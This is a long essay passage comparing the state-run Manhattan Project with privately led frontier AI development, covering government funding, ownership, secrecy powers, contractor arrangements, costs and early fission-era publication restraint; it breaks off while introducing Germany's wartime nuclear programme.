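# Government-led and private development of transformative military technologies: the Manhattan Project and advanced AI

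## What is being compared: state programmes, private development and the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project was the US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946. Scientists had openly published the discovery of nuclear fission in 1939, and the project used it in secret to develop a weapon that the state paid for and owned. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) comes mostly from private companies, which raise their own money and sell access to their models.

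Even so, Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds comparisons between the two throughout government rhetoric and press coverage. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. In February 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2".

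The comparison raises two questions. The first is whether the bomb's path from university laboratory to state secret was typical of technologies with great military value or a result of the Second World War. The second is whether AI is on the same path.

### Five roles a state can play

"Government" and "private" are too broad as categories, because a state can be involved with a technology in at least five ways. It can fund the work, own the plant or the product, buy the finished product, regulate how others build or use it, or forbid people to disclose it. These roles are often separate, although the US government held all five at once with the atomic bomb.

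NASA helped private companies develop cargo transport to the International Space Station, but took no title to the hardware unless a partner failed to perform. According to *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), the agency contributed a fixed $500 million between 2006 and 2013 and required its partners to find the rest. Its agreement with SpaceX initially promised up to $278 million, payable as the company passed 22 agreed milestones. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, licensed the flights. One partner, Rocketplane Kistler, collapsed after NASA had paid it $32 million. The company blamed its failure to raise private money on NASA's refusal to guarantee a later contract to buy the service. Investors in the programme cared more about whether the government would be a customer than about its development funding.

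Early microchips had the reverse arrangement, in which the government bought the technology but did not always fund its development. Berlin (2001), in *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968*, cites figures showing that the US government bought every integrated circuit produced in 1962, 72 per cent in 1965 and 37 per cent in 1968. Fairchild, the firm where Noyce co-invented the device, had no military support for the work, unlike Texas Instruments and other competitors, according to the Engineering and Technology History Wiki's *Oral-History:Robert N. Noyce*.

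A state can also own part of a company without controlling it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, a 9.9 per cent stake costing roughly $8.9 billion. Intel announced that the holding would be passive, with no board seat or other governance or information rights.

The clearest case of regulation alone comes from AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies training models above a certain size to tell the government about their plans and precautions, and to hand over the results of tests in which staff try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The government neither paid for those models nor owned them. The requirements were also limited. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that companies never had to run any specific test or report any specific capability.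 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The US government can impose secrecy on some research that it neither funded nor owns. It can usually classify only information that it owns or controls, but the Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for nuclear weapons and related matters. Information on these subjects is secret until the government declassifies it, no matter who produced it. In June 2001 the Department of Energy used that power on a privately developed method of enriching uranium, for the first time in over twenty years according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* explains that the method was SILEX, a laser process that Australian scientists had developed in 1992. That article wrongly described SILEX as the only case of its kind. A correction from the Federation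 of American Scientists cites two officials who headed the department's classification office, one of whom recalled similar treatment of laser-fusion work at a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s.

Outside the nuclear field, the government has a weaker power over patents. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets it withhold a patent and bar the inventor from disclosing the invention, even when the invention is wholly private. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page counts 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. Most orders cover work that the government sponsored, though the Federation of American Scientists (2016) found 49 in fiscal 2016 that applied to private inventors.

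"Government-led" and "private" development are two ends of a scale. In government-led development, the state sets the goal, provides the money and owns or controls the result, whoever does the work. In private development, firms set the goal, raise the money and own the result, even if the state is a customer or regulator. SpaceX's cargo capsule falls somewhere between the two.

A government can also move far along the scale without buying anything. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president steer the supply of essential materials and compel firms to accept defence contracts. Read literally, the Act might allow a government project to take up the computing power that everyone else needs for frontier AI, with much the same result as nationalisation (the state taking ownership of a firm or its key assets). Lawyers dispute whether this reading is valid.

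### The Manhattan Project in outline

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found evidence of it in December 1938 after bombarding uranium with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had broken into two lighter ones, converting a little of its mass into a great deal of energy. Each split also releases neutrons, usually two, which can split more nuclei. In the right material, this chain reaction grows fast enough to cause an explosion.

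Getting the material was the hard part. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction that a bomb needs. Uranium-235 can, but it makes up only about 0.7 per cent. The two are chemically identical, so engineers have to separate them by their very small difference in weight, a process called enrichment. The other route uses uranium-238, some of which captures neutrons inside a reactor and decays into plutonium, a new element that also fissions and that chemists can extract. Nobody knew in 1942 which route would work in time, so the project pursued both at once (Fehner and Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2012).

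Washington had spent little on the question before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The Army set up its Manhattan District on 18 June 1942 and put Leslie Groves in charge that September, by the chronology of the National Park Service. In December a team under Enrico Fermi ran the first reactor, in Chicago. Groves sent uranium enrichment to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plutonium production to Hanford in Washington State and bomb design to Los Alamos in New Mexico, where J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak and cost $2.2 billion. Because workers came and went, the total was far higher: over 500,000, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*

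The first test, on 16 July 1945, used a plutonium device and released energy equal to about 21,000 tons of TNT. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* reports that the two bombs had directly killed more than 200,000 people by the end of that year. In 1946 Congress transferred the plants and laboratories to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which kept atomic research and development a government monopoly.

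### How companies make a frontier AI model

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To train one, developers run a neural network, a program whose output depends on those numbers, over enormous amounts of text. At each step the program predicts the next fragment of a word, and the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips do this arithmetic in data centres that can draw as much power as a small city, and one training run may take months.

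The total number of operations is the model's training compute, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The threshold in Biden's order was 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. A second phase of training rewards useful answers and finished tasks, such as computer code that passes its tests. Researchers choose the data, design the network, run many smaller experiments to find which changes are worth scaling up, and test the model for dangerous abilities. The finished weights cost almost nothing to copy, and a thief needs only the file that contains them to obtain the model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to keep their weights from a determined foreign state without government help.

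The companies developing the most advanced AI in late 2026 are mostly American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their main foreign rivals are Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Private firms also design and manufacture the chips, and investors, parent companies and customers supply most of the money. Governments buy the models and test some of them, but the companies have generally decided whether to release them. Gibbons likens this power of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to a US president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch, though the harm from a released model would come later and through other people's misuse. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in September 2025 that such a small state role was a departure from nuclear weapons and space exploration.

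Both technologies depend on a scarce physical input as well as on ideas, bomb material for one and computing power for the other. In 1942 only a government at war had much use for a uranium enrichment plant, whereas AI chips earn money from ordinary customers. That difference alone might explain why the state had to pay for the bomb and has not had to pay for frontier AI.

### Three claims and the evidence on them

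Talk of a new Manhattan Project tends to bundle together three claims that could be true or false separately:

1. State money and the war made the atomic bomb possible when it came.
2. AI is following the same course.
3. Militaries probably hold technology of this kind before the public hears of it.

The claim about the bomb is about timing, since fission was public knowledge by 1939 and some country might well have built a weapon eventually. Archives, contracts and official histories can establish who paid and who decided, but not what would have happened in a peaceful 1940s. The official histories also have an interested publisher. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* shows that the department descends from the project, still owns most of its main sites and says it is proud of its heritage. This is some reason to read its judgements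 alongside those of outside historians, but not to distrust its dates and sums.

Comparing the Manhattan Project with rival programmes provides a partial check on the effect of money. The United States was the only country to get from the laboratory to a usable bomb during the war, and Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, links this to its late entry and the two oceans that protected it. But France was occupied and Britain was fighting for survival, so the countries differed in too many ways to isolate that effect. Statistical studies of wartime research funding avoid relying on a single case by comparing many patents, firms or places. However, they measure the results of ordinary research contracts, which were very different from the Manhattan Project.

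Budgets, contracts and laws are the firmest evidence available on whether AI is on the same course, but they are incomplete. Budgets seldom list AI spending separately, companies disclose what suits them, and classified spending is missing altogether. Public statements are plentiful but less reliable, since a cabinet secretary can say "Manhattan Project 2" without committing any money. The absence of a state AI project today is also only weak evidence against one later. Someone looking at American uranium research in 1940 would have seen a government committee and some modest grants, with little sign of what was coming.

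Surveys and formal models look further ahead, but they also have limits. Expert surveys collect opinions, and even eminent experts can be badly wrong. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed hopes of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. The formal models discussed here are small mathematical accounts of how rivals behave in a race, and their results are only as reliable as their assumptions.

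The claim about militaries rests mainly on declassified cases, which are a skewed sample. Governments tend to declassify successes they are happy to publicise. Programmes that failed quietly leave fewer public records, and those that are still secret leave none. Nobody keeps a list of the technologies in which the military was level with the public or behind it, and without one the word "probably" is hard to justify. The number of secrecy orders on patents helps only a little, because it proves that hidden inventions exist but doesn't measure how advanced they are.

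AI development also leaves indirect evidence, because chips, electricity use and well-known researchers are difficult to hide. How far to trust that reasoning is an open question. Fehner and Gosling write that most Americans were astounded in August 1945 to learn of a secret government operation with a payroll and labour force comparable to those of the car industry.

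## Who paid for nuclear research and who built the bomb

Charitable foundations and universities paid for most American nuclear physics before the war. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at the University of California in Berkeley, built his first cyclotron in 1930. A cyclotron drives charged particles in circles inside a magnet until they move fast enough to break up atomic nuclei. Faster particles need bigger magnets, so each new machine cost more than the last. Lawrence got early support from the Research Corporation, a foundation funded by patent income. In April 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation pledged $1.15 million towards a cyclotron with a 184-inch magnet.

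Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had less success raising private money. In London in 1934 he applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction, more than four years before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He cared more about controlling the idea than profiting from it, and in 1936 he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When news of fission reached New York in 1939, he borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent the radium he needed for an experiment on uranium.

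### From $6,000 to an Army programme

President Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that Germany might be working towards a bomb. The committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for chain-reaction experiments at Columbia University, where Szilard was working with Enrico Fermi. The government's first payment, $6,000 in February 1940, came from the Army and Navy, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account that the physicist Henry Smyth wrote in 1945. In April 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation promised Lawrence about 190 times that amount. Gosling concludes that private foundations were the main funders of work on chain reactions and uranium separation throughout 1939 and 1940.

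Larger sums required a new kind of agency. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the privately endowed Carnegie Institution, wanted the government to organise science for a war he thought the United States would have to join. In June 1940 he won Roosevelt's approval for the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) in less than ten minutes. The NDRC had its own funds, unlike the Uranium Committee, which had depended on the armed services. A year later Bush moved up to head the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which reported directly to the president. Both bodies worked mainly by contract, so the government paid for research while most scientists stayed in their own laboratories. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) notes that people who want to copy wartime science often invoke the Manhattan Project, although OSRD started and managed the wider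 effort, in which fission was one of dozens of programmes.

The uranium grants stayed modest because a bomb still looked remote. A National Academy of Sciences panel told Bush in May 1941 that one could not be ready before 1945, and a second report in July predicted no immediate applications. That month Bush saw a draft from the British MAUD Committee estimating that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb and that one could be ready in about two years. Bush took these findings to Roosevelt in October. The president told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but to go no further without permission.

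In November 1941 a third Academy report estimated that separating enough uranium would cost between $50 million and $100 million. By the end of 1945 the three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge had cost about $1 billion. A private investor relying on the best advice available in 1941 would have needed at least ten times the expected sum.

The attack on Pearl Harbor removed the limit on spending. Eleven days later, Lawrence received $400,000 for his work on separation, and by the spring of 1942 the project was short of time rather than money. Bush then arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over engineering, procurement and the choice of sites, along with about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget. OSRD kept roughly $30 million for university research and pilot plants. The Corps knew how to build on a large scale, and an armed service could keep the work secret. Leslie Groves took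 command in September 1942, and on 28 December Roosevelt approved a programme for which Bush had itemised $500 million.

### What it cost and how many people worked on it

The Manhattan District's monthly spending rose from $24,000 in September 1942 to a peak of $111 million in August 1944. These figures come from a table in the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, posted the table in reply to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013).

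The monthly entries in the same table add up to about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945 and reach $2.19 billion only in December 1946. The common figure of about $2.2 billion, which Gosling gives for Groves's spending by the end of the war, is therefore too high for that date.

The best cost breakdown by site stops at the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) both include it. Their figures agree because both come from the commission's history, so neither independently confirms the other.

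| Site or item | Purpose | Cost to end of 1945 ($ million) | Share of total | Part listed as "plant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion | 512 | 27% | 89% |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium with magnets | 478 | 25% | 63% |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium by thermal diffusion | 16 | 1% | 68% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | Headquarters, utilities, experimental reactor | 183 | 10% | 62% |
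| Hanford | Making plutonium | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Special materials | Mostly uranium, also graphite and fluorine | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | Designing the bombs | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | Work outside the main sites | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | Administration | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | Backup for the Hanford reactors | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

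Oak Ridge and Hanford together took 84 per cent of the money. The official history does not define its "plant" column. Wellerstein reads it as construction and other one-off costs, and concludes that nearly three-quarters of the spending went on building a production system. But the column also includes 91 per cent of research and development, which can hardly all have been factory building. A safer estimate of research spending is the research line plus the whole cost of Los Alamos, which comes to less than 8 per cent of the total, although the other lines must contain some research too.

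The workforce was divided in much the same way. According to Wellerstein, using a once-secret personnel report, contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, and Los Alamos never accounted for more than a couple of thousand. Turnover was very high, and construction crews at Hanford lost an average of 20 per cent of their workers every month. Some were sacked for absenteeism, but many more left because of illness, bad conditions or a better job. By the end of 1946 the project had made about 610,000 hires. Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, but he had to assume a steady rate of replacement, and his figure counts anyone hired twice as two people.

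Oak Ridge probably used far less electricity than is often claimed. Gosling writes that by the end of the war it was consuming a seventh of all the electricity produced in the United States. Wellerstein, replying to a reader, says that Cameron Reed checked the electricity records and found a figure of about 0.9 per cent.

### Several routes at once

Bush's advisers had four ways to make bomb material in the spring of 1942, and none had produced a useful amount. A centrifuge would spin uranium gas so that the heavier atoms moved outwards. Gaseous diffusion would pump the gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter atoms cross slightly more easily. The electromagnetic method would send charged uranium atoms past a magnet, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. The fourth method was a reactor, or "pile", to make plutonium. The advisers could not choose among the methods,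 and in May they recommended pushing all four towards production.

In November the Army's policy committee dropped the centrifuge because Westinghouse's test model kept shaking itself apart. It decided to build full-scale plants for the other three methods without building pilot plants first. Fermi had not yet run his pile, and the diffusion group at Columbia had not yet separated any uranium-235. In the late summer of 1943, when work on K-25, the diffusion plant, was under way, nobody could yet make a good enough barrier for it. K-25 became the most expensive plant in the project, at half a billion dollars. A company board would have had trouble justifying that much spending on an unproven process to its shareholders.

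Skipping the pilot stage also caused failures. The first electromagnetic units at Y-12 leaked, short-circuited and were pulled out of line by their own magnets. Groves shut one group down in December 1943 and sent its magnet coils back to the manufacturer. The first four groups did not run together until April 1944, four months late. By then Groves planned to combine methods instead of relying on one, with one plant enriching uranium slightly and passing it to another.

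The third enrichment method in that combination came from outside the Army programme. Philip Abelson had been working on thermal diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes between a hot wall and a cold one. The Uranium Committee rejected the method in 1940, and Bush judged in 1942 that it would take too long, but the Navy kept funding it. In April 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer told Groves that Abelson's output could feed Y-12. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build a plant with 2,142 columns, more than twenty times as many as Abelson had. The plant cost about $16 million, a small sum by the project's standards, and existed only because a second government funder had disagreed with the first. The government's judgement was not always good, since its committees also abandoned the centrifuge, which later became the world's standard method of enrichment.

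### Priorities, silver and land

Money alone could not secure all the materials the project needed. Under wartime controls, federal agencies rated each order for scarce materials, and suppliers filled the highest-rated orders first. The bomb project had a poor rating in the summer of 1942, but Groves got a better one within two days of taking over. In its own history of the system, the Manhattan District (1947) admits that the pace of work depended largely on these priorities, and describes how ratings rose gradually throughout the war as every programme tried to get ahead of the others.

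The Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets at Y-12 because copper was scarce. It also took 59,000 acres in Tennessee, where about 3,000 people left their homes within weeks, and nearly half a million acres around Hanford. If a private firm had bought the land one farm at a time, any owner could have held out for a higher price, and word of the purchases would have spread.

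In one case, private foresight helped the government get uranium. In 1940, before any government asked it to, a Belgian mining company shipped 1,200 tons of very rich uranium ore from the Congo to a warehouse on Staten Island in New York. The project later needed 150 tons of ore to last until mid-1944.

Groves also had unusual freedom to make mistakes. Gosling calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. As long as the White House supported him, he could expect funding and did not have to defend each failure in public.

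### The firms that built and ran the plants

Private companies did most of the work. The government usually owned the site and equipment, while a firm or university hired the staff and ran the site under contract, an arrangement known as government-owned, contractor-operated. At Y-12, Stone & Webster built the plant, Tennessee Eastman (a Kodak subsidiary) operated it, and Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers made the equipment. Kellex, which the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg had created for the job, designed K-25, and Union Carbide ran it. The University of California held the contract to operate Los Alamos.

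DuPont had the largest single job. It designed, built and ran the reactors and chemical plants at Hanford, and put up a construction camp for as many as 51,000 people. In the autumn of 1942, Groves told the company's executives that no other firm could do the work and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. They were reluctant. DuPont's engineers had concluded that regular plutonium production by 1945 was unlikely, even if every assumption turned out well.

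DuPont agreed to take its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* traces this to the First World War, when DuPont had supplied 40 per cent of the Allies' smokeless powder and its critics afterwards called it a "merchant of death". Its president, Walter Carpenter, did not want the company to make a profit that anyone could hold against it. He would have preferred no fee, but the lawyers needed one. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that the government took so long to close the contract that DuPont did not receive its dollar until 1950. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide were less cautious and took larger fees on top of their costs.

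DuPont gave up profit, and in return the government agreed to cover any losses or liabilities the company might incur. Ordinary contracts did not account for the hazards of nuclear work. Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* reproduces a passage from Groves's memoir, which explains that Bush wrote to Roosevelt about why the United States should take responsibility for the unusual dangers, and that DuPont received a copy with the president's initials on it. The title refers to workers who had painted watch dials with radium and fell ill years later. DuPont could not have estimated the cost of injuries that might appear decades later, and it is hard to see who would have insured the company against them.

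DuPont insisted on full control of the engineering too. This irritated the Chicago physicists, who had designed the first reactor and who complained that their laboratory was becoming a DuPont subsidiary. The arrangement suited Groves because the company would co-ordinate everything itself.

DuPont could also leave. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement at Hanford, and a plea from the secretary of war did not change Carpenter's mind. General Electric took over. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked DuPont to build the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, which Carpenter calls "another one" in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Walter S. Carpenter's Interview*. The fee was again one dollar, but this time the company's president wanted a letter from President Truman confirming that the country needed the plant.

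### Who owned the inventions

The law professor Picker (2014) describes two standard patent clauses in the government's wartime research contracts. Under the long form, the contractor could patent what it invented and the government received a free licence for defence purposes. Under the short form, the government decided whether anyone would patent the invention and who would control the rights. Picker presumes that the government gained its control over atomic inventions through short-form contracts. DuPont's contract went further and gave all patent rights to the government from the start.

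Bush and Groves both promoted this policy, according to Wellerstein's *Atomic Patents*. *Patenting the bomb* describes it as a secret attempt to gain a monopoly on the patents needed for nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Patents are normally public, but the officials could file applications and keep them secret, and an application would block anyone who later claimed the same idea. By January 1947, Wellerstein reports, the project's patent office had recorded 5,600 inventions, ranging from the processing of raw ore to the bomb. It had approved about 2,100 patent applications and filed 1,250.

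The system did not cover some important inventions that were older than the project. Fermi and his colleagues in Rome had patented the use of slow neutrons, which every reactor at Hanford relied on. The Manhattan Project used this private property without having paid for it, and *Slow Neutrons* recounts the long dispute that followed over what royalties the US government owed the inventors.

### State monopoly and the opening of 1954

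Congress replaced this improvised control with a law. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the new civilian commission took over the project's property at the start of 1947. The Act gave the commission ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb and of nearly all the plants that could produce that material. It also banned patents on atomic weapons. Its secrecy rule, which was later applied to the SILEX enrichment process, covered information about weapons and bomb material from the moment the information was created.

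The monopoly covered ownership more than labour. General Electric ran Hanford, Union Carbide stayed at Oak Ridge and the University of California stayed at Los Alamos. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* describes how the commission applied the wartime arrangement to research, with the government continuing to own the national laboratories' buildings and equipment and universities supplying the scientists.

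By the early 1950s the commission had reactors that could plausibly generate electricity, but the law barred private companies from owning them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let firms build and own reactors under a federal licence, gave them access to some of the secret information they needed, and allowed patents on civilian uses. The government kept its monopoly on owning the fuel until 1964. Firms still hesitated because no insurer would cover the worst accident, a risk that had also concerned DuPont. In 1957 Congress capped their liability and promised public money to pay claims above what private insurance covered.

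### Could anyone but a state have done it?

The discoveries needed neither large sums from the state nor compulsion. By March 1940 university physicists had shown which kind of uranium splits most readily, and in February 1941 a Berkeley team identified plutonium with the help of Lawrence's cyclotron. Some of the hard science was still unfinished when the project began in 1942, although Martin and Halina argue otherwise in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. In November 1941 the best estimate of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 2 to 100 kilograms. Physicists doubled their figure for bomb material in late 1942, and Oppenheimer warned of another threefold increase the following summer. In August 1942 the Chicago chemists had only a microscopic sample of plutonium and had to design a factory based on it. But these questions cost far less to answer than the plants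 cost to build. Foundations that could find $1.15 million for a cyclotron might have funded much more of the work, perhaps up to a first small reactor.

The plants did need state money, because of the risk as much as the cost. Brookings puts the project's cost up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, less than the $24 billion the Army spent on small arms and under a third of what it spent on tanks. The country could clearly afford it. But a private investor would have faced poor odds, a cost that rose more than tenfold and a product with only one lawful customer. Martin and Halina doubt that even a rich state will spend on this scale outside wartime. They point to the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 after its cost reached the equivalent of $1.4 billion in wartime dollars. Savannah River is a counterexample, since an arms race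 was apparently enough to secure the money without a declared war. The government asked DuPont to build the plant in June 1950, just before the Korean War began, and Carpenter recalled that it cost three or four times as much as the old ones.

The Manhattan Project depended less on coercive powers than it appears to have done. Groves needed top priority and borrowed silver largely because the war had made copper, skilled labour and electronic parts scarce. In peacetime he could have bought most of these on the open market. Compulsory purchase of land saved months and protected secrecy, which mattered more for a weapon than it would have for a power station. The state recruited DuPont, its most important contractor, by persuasion rather than compulsion. It appealed to patriotism and promised to cover the company's losses, a promise that only a government could credibly make.

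The government also could not have managed without the firms. The Army had built the Pentagon, but it had never designed a chemical plant that people had to operate by remote control from behind concrete. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". The years after 1954 give a rough idea of what private money might have done alone. Companies built reactors with their own capital because they could sell the electricity, but they started from designs the state had paid to develop, bought enrichment from plants it had built, and relied on it to limit their liability. Without the war, private industry might well have still reached nuclear power, though more slowly, but it had no commercial reason to build a plant like K-25 to make weapons-grade uranium.

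## How the war shaped nuclear research, and what rival states did

The war brought government money for plants like K-25, and it also changed how physicists shared their results. At the start of 1939, groups in Paris, Berlin, Copenhagen and New York read each other's fission results within weeks. By the summer of 1940, American physicists were withholding their most important results from publication. The United States was still at peace, but they did this mainly because they feared that Germany was trying to build an atomic bomb.

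### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

In 1935, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Leo Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results privately instead of publishing them. Leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

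The discovery of fission made the question of secrecy urgent. A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released enough neutrons, so the number released was the fact most worth hiding. When Szilard asked Enrico Fermi in January 1939 to keep such work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, that both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction because he considered it unlikely, while Szilard thought it safer to assume that one would happen and take precautions.

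On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, head of a competing group in Paris, to say that a telegram might follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot on another matter and mentioned his own fission research, but did not mention secrecy. No telegram came for weeks, and in March Joliot's group published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

Physicists at Columbia reached the same result by mid-March. They were finishing their papers when German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. They sent the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day, but soon asked the journal to hold them back. Szilard and his friends then quickly recruited others to a plan under which physicists would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Two prominent British physicists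 promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed to go along even though he doubted that a bomb would work. At the end of March, Victor Weisskopf, a friend of one of Joliot's colleagues, cabled the proposal to Paris.

Joliot refused to join the secrecy pact. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. He also needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and he expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. A news report also hurt the plan by wrongly claiming that a group in Washington had already announced the French result. That group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, which could not sustain a chain reaction. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, part of the US government's history of the project, attributes the plan's collapse to Joliot. But George Pegram, the senior physicist whom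 the Columbia group had asked to decide, also concluded that secrecy was hopeless, without knowing how many people Szilard had won over.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Two days later, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives. Weart argues that the French paper set off official research in Germany and Britain, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. This may overstate the paper's influence, as *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) traces another German approach to the government that month to a physics colloquium in Göttingen. Since several groups had detected the neutrons independently within weeks, a pact not to publish would probably have gained months rather than years.

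### The voluntary ban of 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany began holding back fission papers once the war started in September 1939. In the neutral United States, Szilard could only start with his own work, and in February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper on how to build a reactor. He then persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis, and Pegram persuaded an angry Fermi not to publish a measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. In May, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, agreed to withhold a paper predicting that reactors would produce the element later named plutonium.

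The gaps showed in June, when the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reporting that they had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not noticed the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee let harmless papers through and circulated the rest to a few researchers. Weart dates Breit's proposal to about the beginning of June, while *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* places it at a meeting in April.

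The government took no part in this censorship. When Szilard raised the matter with the Uranium Committee in April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that physicists were now "essentially on a war basis". France was falling at the time, and Pearl Harbor was eighteen months away. The ban unavoidably created a clue of its own, the sudden silence in the journals, which a Soviet physicist later noticed.

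### The Einstein letter and compartmentalised work

Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller conceived the letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. They wanted Einstein to sign it because Roosevelt would recognise his name. The letter supported its warning by noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. This was good evidence of German interest, since, according to Reed, a conference in Berlin on 29 April had recommended securing the country's uranium and banning its export. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October.

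Fear of Germany got the scientists a hearing but very little money. Naval officers gave Columbia $1,500 after Fermi visited them in March 1939, and a payment of $6,000 later followed Einstein's letter. Between the autumn of 1940 and Pearl Harbor, government contracts for fission and uranium separation totaled about $300,000. Larger sums came only after the British MAUD report and Pearl Harbor.

By then the fear had grown, and many people thought Germany might be up to two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, warned Vannevar Bush that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German physicists knew what he knew and had started earlier. His warning also supported a request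 to speed up his own project.

Under the Army, scientists had to keep secrets from their colleagues as well as from other countries. Leslie Groves wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) explains that Groves regarded the scientists' work as crucial but still only one component among many, which may be why he saw no need for them to know the whole plan. J. Robert Oppenheimer and others objected that science couldn't work that way, and they won considerable openness inside Los Alamos, according to Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*. This openness covered physics and engineering, but most of the scientists had no access to intelligence about Germany, even though many had joined because of the German threat.

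### What Germany was doing

Germany had a military nuclear programme before the United States had formed a committee on the subject. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the Army Ordnance Office took over fission research in September 1939 and released physicists from military service to work on it. The group, which became known as the Uranium Club, consisted of a few dozen scientists at several institutes. Werner Heisenberg was its leading theorist.

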